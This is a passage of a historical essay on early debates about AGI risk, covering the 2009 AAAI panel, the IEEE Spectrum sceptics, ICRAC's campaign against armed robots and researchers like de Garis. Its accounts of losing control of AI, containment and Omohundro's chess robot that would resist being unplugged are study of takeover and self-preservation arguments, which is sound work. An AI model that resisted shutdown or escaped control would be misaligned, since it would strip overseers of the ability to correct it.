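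The research on verification is compatible with almost any view of AGI. An engineer who has never thought about superintelligence still wants to know that an autopilot won't do something unexpected. Horvitz (2014), in *Reflections and Framing*, added that progress on verifying safe behaviour would also be relevant to worries about losing control of intelligent machines. The Singularity Institute hoped for something similar but much harder, a proof about a machine that rewrites itself.

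The other two recommendations are harder to reconcile. The chairs wrote that technical work on the intelligence explosion would probably improve understanding of how likely it was. If researchers still needed that work, they were in a weak position to reassure the public. The panel could reply that people are often right to doubt vague claims before anyone has made them precise. But then the honest message to the public would have been that most researchers doubted there would be an intelligence explosion and few had studied the question.

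The report may also combine the views of people who disagreed. The chairs attributed the request for definitions to "some panelists", who may not have been those most eager to reassure the public. McAllester himself thought an intelligence explosion might come within a couple of decades, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*.

Horvitz's 2014 essay puts the steps in a more sensible order, because it makes reassurance depend on what the research finds. He wrote that people's anxieties deserve attention even if they are unwarranted, and that studies could reduce them by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible or by finding ways to make those outcomes less likely.

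Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to the panel's reassurance in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010). He accepted that people might not need to fear losing control of machines, but he feared what the machines' owners would do with them. He predicted mass unemployment and robot armies that would keep dictators in power. He also thought the rich might buy themselves larger brains, and that society might eventually base people's legal rights on their intelligence. His objection to the panel therefore did not depend on the Singularity Institute's argument about losing control of AI.

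### The nearer-term worries

The panel was much more willing to recommend precautions against crime. Horvitz and Selman imagined malware that would learn about a person or an organisation over a long time and then secretly do something damaging. They knew of no such attack, but they wanted researchers to work on security and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

The Singularity Institute reasoned in a similar way about AGI, which also did not exist yet. The panel had some grounds for treating the two dangers differently. Criminals were already writing computer viruses and had obvious reasons to want cleverer ones, whereas nobody knew how to build an AGI or what it would be like. But society can recover from a wave of computer crime and learn from it, and it may not be able to do the same after losing control of an AGI.

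The Asilomar researchers' worry about crime has come true. They had asked what a criminal could do with a speech program that passed for a human, and criminals have since used cloned voices to impersonate relatives and company executives. Attackers also use AI tools to help break into computer systems. The panel had expected subtler misuse, although the chairs noticed that sophisticated AI methods were becoming available to people well outside the research community.

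Some of the panel's other concerns have also become common. Waltz's subgroup discussed who would be liable when a machine that made medical or military decisions caused unforeseen harm. It also asked how people would respond to machines that appeared to care about them but had no feelings. Horvitz had recently built a mild example, an on-screen face that asked patients about their symptoms. When a mother told it that her child had diarrhoea, it replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A physician told Horvitz that having the machine express sympathy was a good idea, adding, "I have no time for that." Millions of people now confide in chatbots, and psychologists disagree about whether this is good for them.

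The panel deserves credit for these forecasts, but they are only weak evidence that it was also right about AGI. This is because most of the forecasts extended technology that already existed in 2009, which the panel's members knew better than almost anyone.

### The comparison with 1975

Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting" and partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to decide what to do about the hazards of recombinant DNA, a new technique for moving genes between organisms. The biologists had been worried enough to halt some of their own experiments, and their meeting led to safety guidelines that allowed the research to continue. The AAAI chairs hoped to show the same sense of responsibility, and to write a report that scientists and the public would find as clear as the biologists' report.

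"The symbolism stops there," they wrote. The biologists had met during a moratorium and urgently had to deal with a technique that already worked, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" without a moratorium.

About five years later, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman added a practical difference. The DNA experiments posed an immediate risk to the researchers and the public, and physical containment did much to reduce it. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the technologies inside them, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars also need autonomous control.

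In 1975 the biologists who did the experiments raised the alarm themselves, and they met to decide what limits to put on their own work. In 2009, the chairs wrote, some panelists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and they gave Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name as examples. The AI researchers met partly to decide what to tell other people.

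Horvitz kept part of the comparison. He told the New York Times that some AI research might have to take place in a high-security laboratory, and his 2016 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, list the "relevance of containment" among the panel's findings. The interim report does not mention containment.

### The New York Times story

The panel met in private and gave its first public briefing on 15 July 2009, in an hour-long session at IJCAI, a large AI conference in Pasadena. The conference's announcement, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists Horvitz and Selman as moderators and six other members as speakers. McAllester, whose subgroup had dealt with loss of control, was not one of them.

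Ten days later the New York Times published John Markoff's story "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". A picture of a robot plugging itself into a wall socket has the caption "Servant now, master later?" The story begins by describing computer scientists as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control.

Anyone who read only the headline of Markoff's story would have believed nearly the opposite of what the chairs published in August, but the rest of the story is closer to their account. He reported that the researchers thought they were a long way from HAL and generally discounted both centralised superintelligences and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet. Most of the dangers he described were nearer-term, such as job losses, killer robots, and computer viruses so hard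 to exterminate that scientists compared them to cockroaches.

He quoted Tom Mitchell as saying that he went into the meeting "thinking that Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil were far off in their predictions", and that the meeting made him want to be more outspoken. When Mitchell explained what he wanted to be outspoken about, he mentioned the vast amounts of data that companies and others collect about people's lives, so his remarks don't show that he had changed his mind about superintelligence.

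The emphasis on limiting research is harder to check. AAAI had asked the panel to consider guidelines for research, so the members may well have debated limits, but the interim report does not propose any. Markoff's sources had attended the meeting, and he may have heard about discussions that the chairs later left out of the report.

One reader got the opposite impression from the headline's. The blogger who wrote *Imagining the Singularity in 1965* (2009) concluded from the story that the panel had looked at near-term issues and not at superhuman AI, and found the conference not "terribly interesting". Two weeks later he came across AAAI's instructions to the panel and changed his mind. "They're taking this seriously," he wrote. "I'm impressed." (Markoff left a comment on the blog to explain that he had learned about Good's 1965 paper from Horvitz and not, as the blogger had guessed, from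 Wikipedia.)

### The missing critics and the missing final report

None of the 25 members worked at the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, and neither Omohundro nor Goertzel was on the panel. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had just published a book about how to give machines a moral sense. They pointed out in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended.

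Horvitz wanted researchers to reflect on their own field, which would explain why he looked for members inside it, though a membership list does not show whether anyone turned down an invitation. The 2016 AI100 report says the group included scholars of cognitive science, philosophy and law, but the chairs' report calls the panelists "leading AI researchers" and recommends engaging ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars in future work.

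The panel is close to ideal evidence of what eminent AI researchers thought of the risk when they discussed it among themselves, although Horvitz did not choose its members at random. It is much less useful as a judgement on whether the argument for the risk was correct. McAllester took the possibility seriously, but as far as the record shows, nobody who had spent years developing the argument was there to answer objections.

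The public never saw the objections either. Markoff expected a report later in 2009, and the chairs described their August document as interim. Horvitz and Selman's 2012 reprint of it in the book *Singularity Hypotheses* still includes the line that the final report "has not yet been issued". In 2026 AAAI's page about the panel had the chairs' report, the slides from Pasadena and a link to the New York Times story, but no final report, so AAAI almost certainly never published one.

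The panel advised researchers to share the reasons for their comfort but did not set out those reasons itself. Goertzel soon complained that the Singularity Institute had never written down its argument that AGI would probably kill everyone. The most prominent researchers on the other side had not written down their argument either.

*Singularity Hypotheses* printed two replies after the report. Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, thought the panel's conclusions reflected its members' disappointment that the great breakthrough in AI had not come. He believed it might come fairly soon, and mentioned "deep machine learning" as a promising approach. He warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge, whose writing had helped to prompt the study, was less critical. He particularly agreed with the panel about the importance of better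 collaboration between people and machines, and he saw no need for anyone to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, because more people would work on it over time.

### How the members remembered it

Selman's slides describe the mood of 2008–09 more frankly than the interim report does. The general feeling was that developments in AI needed careful study but that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". The panelists felt that warnings about risk, which had come from outside the field, were "too alarmist and perhaps 'over-hyped'". By the time Selman wrote the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had become more concerned.

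Other members later remembered more disagreement. In a 2015 presentation to AI researchers, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz listed "differences of opinion within AI community" about loss of control among the panel's findings. Horvitz's 2016 slides similarly mention "differences" over superintelligence, whereas his 2009 report described "overall skepticism". The slides also include advice to prepare for a jump in what machine learning could do.

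The interim report may have played down disagreements, since McAllester's views suggest that there were some. But the members' memories had probably also changed along with the field. Grosz gave deep learning as an example of a technical surprise that might lead to a jump in capabilities, but the 2009 report mentions neither deep learning nor such a jump. Selman wrote that nobody had predicted the success of deep learning and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. The 2009 report is therefore better evidence of what the panel thought than slides from six or seven years later.

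The panel's most lasting product was the Stanford project known as AI100, which Horvitz proposed in 2014 as a study that would report on AI about every five years for at least a century. Five of the 17 people who wrote its first report had been on the 2009 panel, and the new group was at least as sceptical as the earlier one. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", and wrote that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Two years later, Grosz and Stone wrote that a general-purpose AI "remains science fiction".

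Later progress in AI has undermined that confidence. According to the 2016 report, each application of AI needed years of specialised research, but the leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose models that write software, prove theorems and hold conversations without anyone building a separate program for each task. These systems have not wiped out humanity, so the prediction that AI would pose no imminent threat has held up better than the description of the technology behind it.

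Some of the panel's members now give the long term more weight. In *Now, Later, and Lasting*, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) criticised the growing divide between researchers who study AI's short-term effects and those who study its long-term effects, and called both "of critical importance". Horvitz and two of his three co-authors, Stone and Sheila McIlraith, served on the 2009 panel.

AAAI published another presidential report on the future of AI in March 2025, covering 17 topics. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) introduces a series of video discussions in which members of the report team discuss its chapters. Horvitz and Stuart Russell took part in the first discussion, which was about AGI. Russell, a co-author of the field's standard textbook, had warned for years that highly capable machines with the wrong goals might cause human extinction.

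## The different reasons for dismissing the risk

The AAAI panel recorded that its members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion but gave almost none of their reasons. Other critics published theirs, but they often disagreed with one another, so proving one wrong would not have answered the rest. Some thought a machine could never match a human mind, while others thought this was possible but too far off to be worth planning for. Others called belief in the singularity a religion in disguise, or complained that it distracted people from the harm that much simpler machines could already do.

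Many of those who dismissed the risk wrote for a special report on the singularity that *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large professional body for engineers, published in June 2008. Its executive editor, Glenn Zorpette, said in the Scientific American podcast *One Singular Sensation* (2008) that the idea came from the fifteenth anniversary of Vernor Vinge's essay. The host suggested that the whole point of the issue was to call the singularity garbage, and Zorpette replied that "we had a lot of problems with a number of the scenarios". Still, he gave Vinge the last word, printed an article by Robin Hanson, and mostly chose contributors who had not taken sides in public.

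The magazine also asked ten scientists, investors and technology executives when the singularity would happen. Only three expected it within 70 years, according to Science Fiction Biology's *The Singularity* (2008), a blog post about the issue. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker answered "Never, ever" in the poll, which appears in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008). He wrote that being able to picture a future does not make it likely, and gave the example of the domed cities and nuclear-powered cars that people imagined when he was a child. He added, "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust".

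This is a good answer to anyone who expected faster chips to produce intelligence by themselves, but the Singularity Institute thought that software was the main obstacle. Pinker also did not rule out thinking machines. *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015) argued that reasoning is a physical process of calculation. His real objection, as the title suggests, was that a machine able to think need not want to dominate anyone.

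Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing, also told the magazine that a runaway explosion of intelligence would never happen, because exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time, which always run short eventually. Yet he expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, and thought "this might happen quickly". A limit on growth is reassuring only if machines reach it before they become dangerous, and Hawkins gave no reason to think they would.

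### Machines can never match minds

The theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow did believe that machines had a permanent limit. He explained why in *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity that he wrote a few days after the New York Times story about the AAAI panel. He had been talking to David McAllester, a panel member, who expected two milestones. First, people would be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became helpful. Later, a computer would build a better version of itself, which would do the same, and so on.

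Fortnow thought McAllester was assuming that humans are "just fancy computers". He believed that people have a self-awareness and a kind of reasoning that machines can never have, and he ended with the sentence "We are more than Turing machines". (A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that can, given enough time and memory, run any program.)

Fortnow suggested, as a personal belief only, that human thought includes something no computation can produce, which would mean that no computer will ever do everything a mind does. One commenter compared him to the 19th-century chemists who thought nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory. Others asked if he was rejecting the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted idea that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Another asked how anyone could say whether self-awareness was computable without a formal definition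 of it.

Two commenters suggested more careful versions of his view. One accepted that a computer might simulate a brain in principle, but imagined that the work might grow as the fourth power of the number of neurons. Each step of simulating 100 billion neurons would then take about 10<sup>44</sup> operations, making the simulation impractical, though he did not think real brains were like this. The other suggested that humans are machines but may never understand themselves well enough to program a computer to think as they do.

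Both suggestions matter only if AI has to copy the brain. Bill Hibbard, who feared what the owners of intelligent machines would do with them, described another route in 2010. He thought machines would eventually match minds because minds have a physical basis. He cited IBM's Watson, a program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and had learned language by statistically analyzing huge amounts of text, as evidence of progress. Hibbard predicted that once machines could also connect words with what they saw and heard, anyone who argued that they did not understand language would "lose a debate with them".

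Hibbard's forecast has held up much better than Fortnow's claim about reasoning, and some of the best evidence comes from Fortnow's own field. In October 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve a basic logic problem called 3SAT. Many complexity theorists had relied on the conjecture to show that other problems were hard. The model refuted it by finding a faster algorithm, whose running time, Aaronson (2026) wrote, scales roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*), where *n* is the size of the problem. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) called the refutation "this week's big news" on the same blog where Fortnow had once said that machines could never reason as people do.

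A machine that can prove theorems may still have no experiences, so this progress does not show that Fortnow was wrong about self-awareness. The neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008) wrote in the special report that people would eventually build a conscious machine, because consciousness depends only on the laws of nature. They thought a system's level of consciousness depends on how much information it generates as a single whole. A digital camera with a million light sensors can record very many different pictures, but each sensor works alone, so on their theory the camera is not conscious.

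Koch and Tononi also proposed testing a machine by asking it to describe concisely what was happening in a picture. No program came close to passing in 2008. AI systems now do this routinely, but that does not establish that they are conscious, because the theory concerns how the parts of a system affect one another, which a caption does not reveal. They also thought that an animal or machine could be conscious without language, emotion or self-reflection, so a chatbot's fluent talk about its feelings would not settle the question either.

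The argument for AGI risk does not depend on whether a machine can be conscious. Stephen Omohundro's chess robot needed a goal and the ability to plan, but it did not need to be aware. Fortnow later came closer to disputing the argument itself. His post *Computers Don't Want* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He had "no doubt" that a crafty, sentient AI determined to destroy humanity could do it, but he now questioned whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

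### AGI is too far away to plan for

Most of the sceptics in the special report accepted that a machine could match a mind one day. The science journalist John Horgan, who wrote the leading article, said on the podcast that there was "nothing mystical" about the brain, but that it was "fantastically complicated", so he did not expect anyone to copy it soon.

The first half of his article, reprinted in Integral Options' *IEEE Spectrum* (2008), sets out the calculation he was attacking. A brain has about a quadrillion connections between its neurons. If each one handles 10 electrical pulses a second, the brain performs 10 quadrillion operations a second. IBM already sold a computer that could reach 3 quadrillion in its largest configuration, though nobody had ordered one that big. Singularity enthusiasts therefore expected computers to overtake brains within about a decade.

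Horgan accepted the forecast about hardware but doubted it meant much. Neuroscientists did not know how the brain encodes information, and some suspected that much of its computing goes on inside cells, through genes and hormones, in which case the estimate might be far too low. No one understood how this activity produces a mind, either. Nobel Prize winner Eric Kandel, who had worked out some of the chemistry of memory in sea slugs, told him that "no one has the foggiest notion". Marvin Minsky admitted that computers lacked the common sense of a toddler and could not tell cats from dogs without painstaking programming.

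Horgan had also seen such forecasts fail. In 1984, while working on a special issue of the same magazine, he edited an article predicting that computers would replace doctors, lawyers, air traffic controllers and pilots. The author thought people might still work as psychotherapists, helping one another cope with the machines. Horgan recalled in 2008 that none of this had happened.

Horgan's evidence works well against Ray Kurzweil's hope of copying a human mind into a computer, which requires a detailed understanding of the brain, but it is much weaker against AGI. Horgan assumed that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, and this turned out to be wrong in most of the ways that matter for AGI. Within a few years of his article, neural networks had learned to tell cats from dogs from labelled photographs. The AI systems of 2026 write software and discuss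 medical symptoms, although neuroscientists still lack a complete theory of how the brain makes a mind.

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked extending graphs into the future. He first denied that technological progress was speeding up. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought that few inventions apart from computers and the birth-control pill had changed his life as much.

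Nordmann argued that even if progress had accelerated, nobody could assume that the acceleration would continue. Moore's Law had held for decades partly because chip companies adopted it as a target and spent vast sums on meeting it, and their own engineers expected it to reach physical limits. Enthusiasts extended it indefinitely and applied it to other fields. Between 2002 and 2006, for example, the rate at which people could send signals from their brains to a computer rose from 2 bits a minute to 40. Some people concluded that these signals would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that they were ignoring how hard users had to concentrate to send each bit.

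Vinge agreed in his own article that anyone who uses trends to make outright forecasts is "asking for embarrassment". He thought the growth of computing power raised the possibility of superhuman intelligence but did not prove that it would arrive. A reader called TomC made a better reply in a 2009 comment below Nordmann's article. He had started listing the inventions of the previous 50 years, expecting the list to be short, and it grew so long that he changed his mind about progress. But he thought the dispute about grandmothers mattered little, because past acceleration would be evidence for a singularity but was not necessary for one. In his view, the main question was whether people could build an AI that improved itself.

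Unlike Kurzweil's forecast, I. J. Good's argument would still be worth answering if Moore's Law ended, but Nordmann did not discuss it. Nordmann was right that you can learn little from a smooth curve unless you know what is driving it, and his warning is useful for reading the graphs that AI companies publish today.

The special report's contributors and the people it polled disagreed widely about dates. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, doubted that the singularity would come in the next couple of centuries. Gordon Moore, of Moore's Law, did not expect it for a long time, if ever, but admitted, "I don't know why I feel that way." The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought truly intelligent machines would arrive gradually, and strongly suspected they would not arrive before 2030. In his view, they would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old,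 the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old, which might take 10 years or 100. When the magazine put similar questions to a new group nine years later, the answers ranged from 2029 to "maybe many hundred years", as Crowder (2017) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

Anyone who used these dates as a reason not to plan also had to assume that early work would be useless or could safely wait. Hofstadter's estimate of centuries would make that fairly plausible, but Brooks's date would not, because a problem that may arrive in 22 years could easily take that long to solve. Brooks's calm came instead from his belief that people would put the new technologies into their own heads and bodies, and so would "always be a step ahead" of their machines.

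By late 2026 Hofstadter's estimate looked far too long, and he had publicly changed his mind about deep learning several years earlier. Brooks's forecast looked better. Progress has been gradual, as he expected, though machines could talk and recognise objects well before they had the dexterity of a six-year-old. His date may still prove right. His reason for not worrying has held up less well than his forecast, because AI has advanced quickly while very few people have any electronics in their brains.

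### The singularity is a religion

Horgan ended his article by turning from the brain to the people who believe in the singularity. The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008) reproduced his closing paragraphs, in which he called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He borrowed the phrase "the rapture for nerds" from the novelist Ken MacLeod. Martin Rees and Eric Horvitz made similar comparisons to the Rapture, when some Christians expect Jesus to carry the faithful up to heaven.

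Zorpette developed the comparison in *Waiting for the Rapture*, his introduction in IEEE Spectrum. He argued that people in every culture have longed to escape death, and that enthusiasts like Kurzweil hoped to do so by copying their minds into computers. These enthusiasts predicted that the necessary breakthroughs would come in a period "so conveniently short" that they might live to benefit. Zorpette asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's belief that some people alive at the time would live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong."

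Much of this is about why people believed in the singularity, not whether it will happen. Someone who believes in it because they are terrified of dying may still be right. Zorpette wrote that most philosophers who had considered the question thought a machine could reproduce everything the brain does, including consciousness, and that "it's a matter of time". He disagreed with Kurzweil about when it would happen, which he could have argued without mentioning anyone's fear of death.

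But a suspicious motive is a good reason to check someone's evidence more carefully. In his *Scientific American* article *In the Year 9595*, Michael Shermer, who edited *Skeptic* magazine, wrote that he became wary whenever a prophet predicted that the greatest event in history would happen in the prophet's own lifetime. He wished that for once somebody would choose the year 2525 or 7510. His suspicion applies more to Kurzweil, who put the singularity in 2045, than to the Singularity Institute, which said it did not know the date and was trying to prevent a disaster.

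People who expected AGI to kill everyone were not comforting themselves with a promise of eternal life. A critic could answer that many religions combine a terrible judgement with salvation for those who listen, and that Friendly AI offered something similar. The resemblance is real and might help explain why the idea attracted such devoted followers, but it is very weak evidence about what a self-improving machine would do.

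Horgan confused these two groups when he interviewed Yudkowsky for a video site in 2008. He later recalled that "it didn't go well", because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil's. In the introduction to a later interview, Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan described Yudkowsky as a stubbornly original thinker and "no one's follower". He still found Yudkowsky's beliefs preposterous, and compared them to the distinguished geneticist Francis Collins's belief that Jesus rose from the dead.

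In 2009 Horgan had gone further in an essay called "Science Cult". The science writer Carl Zimmer, who thought the essay devastating, reported in Scientific American that it called the movement "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". Zimmer went to see for himself and was tempted to reject everything he heard from the people wearing S-shaped lapel pins.

Scholars of religion have since made the comparison with less scorn. Geraci and Robinson (2019) argue that scientists and engineers who promote a future of cyborgs and uploaded minds "have engaged in religious work". A reader could accept this claim about the part such ideas play in people's lives without deciding whether the technology will work.

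Critics still compare the movement to a religion, since improvements in AI cannot show whether the comparison is right. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, writes of an "AI eschatology community", which he first came across in 2013 while helping to start Facebook's AI laboratory. Eschatology is the branch of theology concerned with the end of the world. Adams also argues, on non-religious grounds, that the community relies on intuitions about "intelligence" that have no technical definition. He recommends computational complexity, the mathematical study of which problems are hard, as a more reliable way to think about what AI can and cannot do. Six months later, an AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of that field's standard assumptions. Complexity theory may still be the right tool, but anyone using it to set limits on AI should distinguish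 proven limits from assumed ones.

### Talk of AGI distracts from present harms

Horgan's final complaint was that engineers and scientists should be helping with problems like terrorism, poverty and climate change instead of "indulging in escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies". Nordmann similarly wanted societies to debate the technological changes already under way. Eric Hahn, a former chief technology officer of Netscape, was one of the three people in the poll who expected the singularity within 70 years, but even he thought that improving the health and education of existing people would do far more good over the next few decades.

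Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, worried about a more specific present danger. He told Times Higher Education (*Danger, danger*, 2009) that he learned of plans for killer robots in early 2007 and then spent six months reading US Air Force documents. He feared people giving "dumb" machines the power to kill, not a superintelligent Terminator. The Geneva Conventions require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, and Sharkey said no software could do either.

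Sharkey (2008) was concerned about robots looking after children and old people as well as robots carrying weapons. *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics*, his article in *Science*, estimated that the world already had about 5.5 million service robots and would have 11.5 million by 2011.

"I have no concern whatsoever about robots taking control," Sharkey said in a news story that Here's the News (2008) reposted. Machines "do not have a will or a desire", he told *New Scientist* the following summer, "so why would they 'want' to take over?" (quoted in World of Weird Things' *artificial intelligence gets a reality check*, 2009). Omohundro's chess robot was already a reply to this, since it needed only a goal to have a reason to resist being unplugged. Sharkey also doubted that a machine could have animal-like intelligence, and thought the intelligence in a program belonged to its designer.

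Sharkey thought that believing in intelligent machines was itself dangerous. People naturally see robots as alive, and he compared robot builders to the makers of ancient automata, who used tricks to make their machines seem magical. According to Futurismic's *The dangerous dream of artificial intelligence* (2009), he argued that the more people believed the illusion, the sooner they would hand over "wars, policing and care of the vulnerable" to machines with no understanding or compassion. He thought the armed forces had already made this mistake, with a view of AI "based on science fiction".

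This is a better argument than the general complaint about distraction, because it explains how the talk could lead to harm. It was also compatible with the Singularity Institute's views. Sharkey was describing the robots of 2009, and nobody at the institute thought those robots were intelligent enough to fight wars. A person could consistently campaign against using such robots as weapons and also worry about what would happen when machines became more intelligent.

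The general complaint assumes that attention and money spent on AGI would otherwise have gone to more urgent problems. There was little money to divert, because the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute were both tiny. The complaint is more plausible for attention. Sharkey recalled that when newspaper reporters rang and he told them that robots would not take over the world, they used to thank him, hang up and never print his comments. This is one man's experience, but it suggests that reporters looking for a frightening story were less interested in an expert who wanted to discuss something else.

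His belief that only the programmer is intelligent is hard to defend now that AI systems find algorithms that none of their designers knew. His worry about people trusting machines too much has held up better. People are more willing to use AI in weapons as it becomes more capable, but it can still misidentify someone, and greater capability does not settle who is responsible for a wrongful death. The choice between present and future dangers has also become less clear, because an AI system that selects its own targets could be either.

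### The campaign against armed robots

In September 2009 Sharkey and three others founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) to campaign for limits on such weapons. Sauer (2011), in *New Scientist*, describes the four as "a robotics expert, a physicist, a bioethicist and a philosopher". They later recalled in *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013) that they had read one another's papers and found they shared the same concerns. They met in Sheffield, with one of them joining online.

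ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called on governments to begin discussing arms control urgently. It proposed that they consider banning autonomous armed systems, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". It also proposed keeping nuclear weapons off unmanned systems and robot weapons out of space. It did not mention AGI.

A longer statement followed a workshop in Berlin in October 2010. Most participants voted for it, though some disagreed with its details or its politics. They feared that armed robots would speed up warfare and make wars easier to start, and argued that at least one person must be legally accountable for any decision to use force. They also hoped that limits on armed robots might stop people from losing control of war to machines, a nightmare they called "so often foretold". Sharkey said he did not fear losing control to robots, but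 here the concern was that people would gradually hand over decisions, not that robots would rise up.

ICRAC attracted people who thought advanced AI could be dangerous. The 21 people who individually endorsed its Berlin statement included Mark Gubrud, who had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in his 1997 article on dangerous technologies, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had complained that the AAAI panel included nobody from machine ethics.

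ICRAC was ridiculed even though it warned about a nearer danger. That month The Register (2010), a technology news site, wrote that "nobody serious has paid Sharkey and his robofear concerns any attention", and made fun of the founders' other interests, such as Robert Sparrow's work on male pregnancy. Critics might just as easily have used the word "robofear" about the Singularity Institute. The first part of ICRAC's mission was to start an international discussion, which is much easier than getting a ban. Less than four years after the article, diplomats in Geneva held the first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons, and Sharkey (2014), in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, announced that the committee had achieved this first part.

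No group from these years seems to have existed solely to deny that AGI was dangerous. Sceptics such as Fortnow, a complexity theorist, could write a blog post about the singularity and then return to their own research. They had little reason to organise, since most AI researchers already agreed with them and the people they disagreed with had very little money or influence.

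## AGI researchers who accepted the danger and kept building

Some researchers expected AGI and thought it might wipe out humanity, but kept working on it. They agreed with neither the sceptics nor the Singularity Institute. They are hard to classify as believers or doubters, because those labels combine three questions: whether AGI is near, whether it is dangerous, and whether anyone should build it.

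Hugo de Garis, Shane Legg, David McAllester and Ben Goertzel all thought AGI could be disastrous. They disagreed about how soon it would come, but none of them concluded that researchers should stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky would not name a date. He thought an AGI without a proof of safety would very probably kill everyone, but he still wanted somebody to build one with such a proof. Jeff Hawkins thought machines more intelligent than their makers might come quickly, but he ruled out an intelligence explosion.

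### De Garis and the war over godlike machines

De Garis, who ran an artificial brain project at Xiamen University in China, made the most lurid forecast. In *The Artilect War*, a paper for the first AGI conference in 2008, he predicted that the question of whether to build godlike machines would dominate world politics and lead to a war that killed billions late in this century. He called the machines artilects, short for "artificial intellects". One group, the Cosmists, would want to build them, as a kind of scientific religion and the next step in evolution. The Terrans would oppose building them, for fear that a superior machine might come to see humans as pests. A third group, the Cyborgs, would want to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains, and the Terrans would treat them as enemies too.

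He estimated the machines' power with simple arithmetic. He put the brain at 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second, using the same calculation that John Horgan attacked. He then extended Moore's Law to about 2020, by which time he expected a handheld device to store one bit on every atom. If each atom could switch in a quadrillionth of a second, the device would process about 10<sup>40</sup> bits a second, a trillion trillion times as many as a brain. Nobody has built such a device. He admitted that the best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to his figure for the brain but far from intelligent. He expected neuroscientists to supply the missing knowledge once they could study the brain with molecule-sized robots.

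De Garis predicted that as household robots became cleverer each year, people would become alarmed, form political parties, and eventually murder the heads of robot companies and burn down their factories. The Terrans would know that they could not win once artilects existed, so they would have to start the war before then. The Cosmists could read the Terrans' arguments and would arm themselves in advance. De Garis estimated the war's death toll by extending the trend from the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead) through the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million) to the late 21st century. Three wars are very few to base a trend on, and no war in the six decades before he wrote had killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

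De Garis usually ended his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, his name for godlike machines, despite the risk that they might decide to wipe us out. The result was usually between 60/40 in favour and 60/40 against. He did not report how many people voted, or where, and people who go to a talk on this subject are not typical of the public. The vote was also yes or no, with no option to wait until the machines were safer. Still, his question mentioned extinction, which pollsters in these years never asked the public about. If his recollection is right, about half of the people who had just heard his worst case were willing to go ahead.

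De Garis described himself as "highly ambivalent", like most of his audiences. In 2000 he had told the Discovery Channel that he would die peacefully in his bed but feared for his grandchildren, so he did not think the danger was close. In the same paper he wrote that technologists were creating the problem, and gave his own work as an example. His China-Brain Project had 3 million yuan (a little over $400,000) to build an artificial brain in four years from 15,000 small neural networks. He produced each network by artificial evolution, in which a computer generates many variants, keeps the best and varies them again. He thought this method, among others, would make artilects too complex to predict, and he listed their unpredictability among the Terrans' reasons for stopping the Cosmists.

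De Garis retired in 2010 and took up the study of pure mathematics, according to Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*.

### Legg's forecast

Legg expected AGI much sooner. TIME reported in 2023 that he had first estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 more than two decades earlier, after reading a book by Ray Kurzweil. A New Zealander, he had trained in mathematics and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, according to a notice for one of his talks (estropico, 2009). He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university in 2003.

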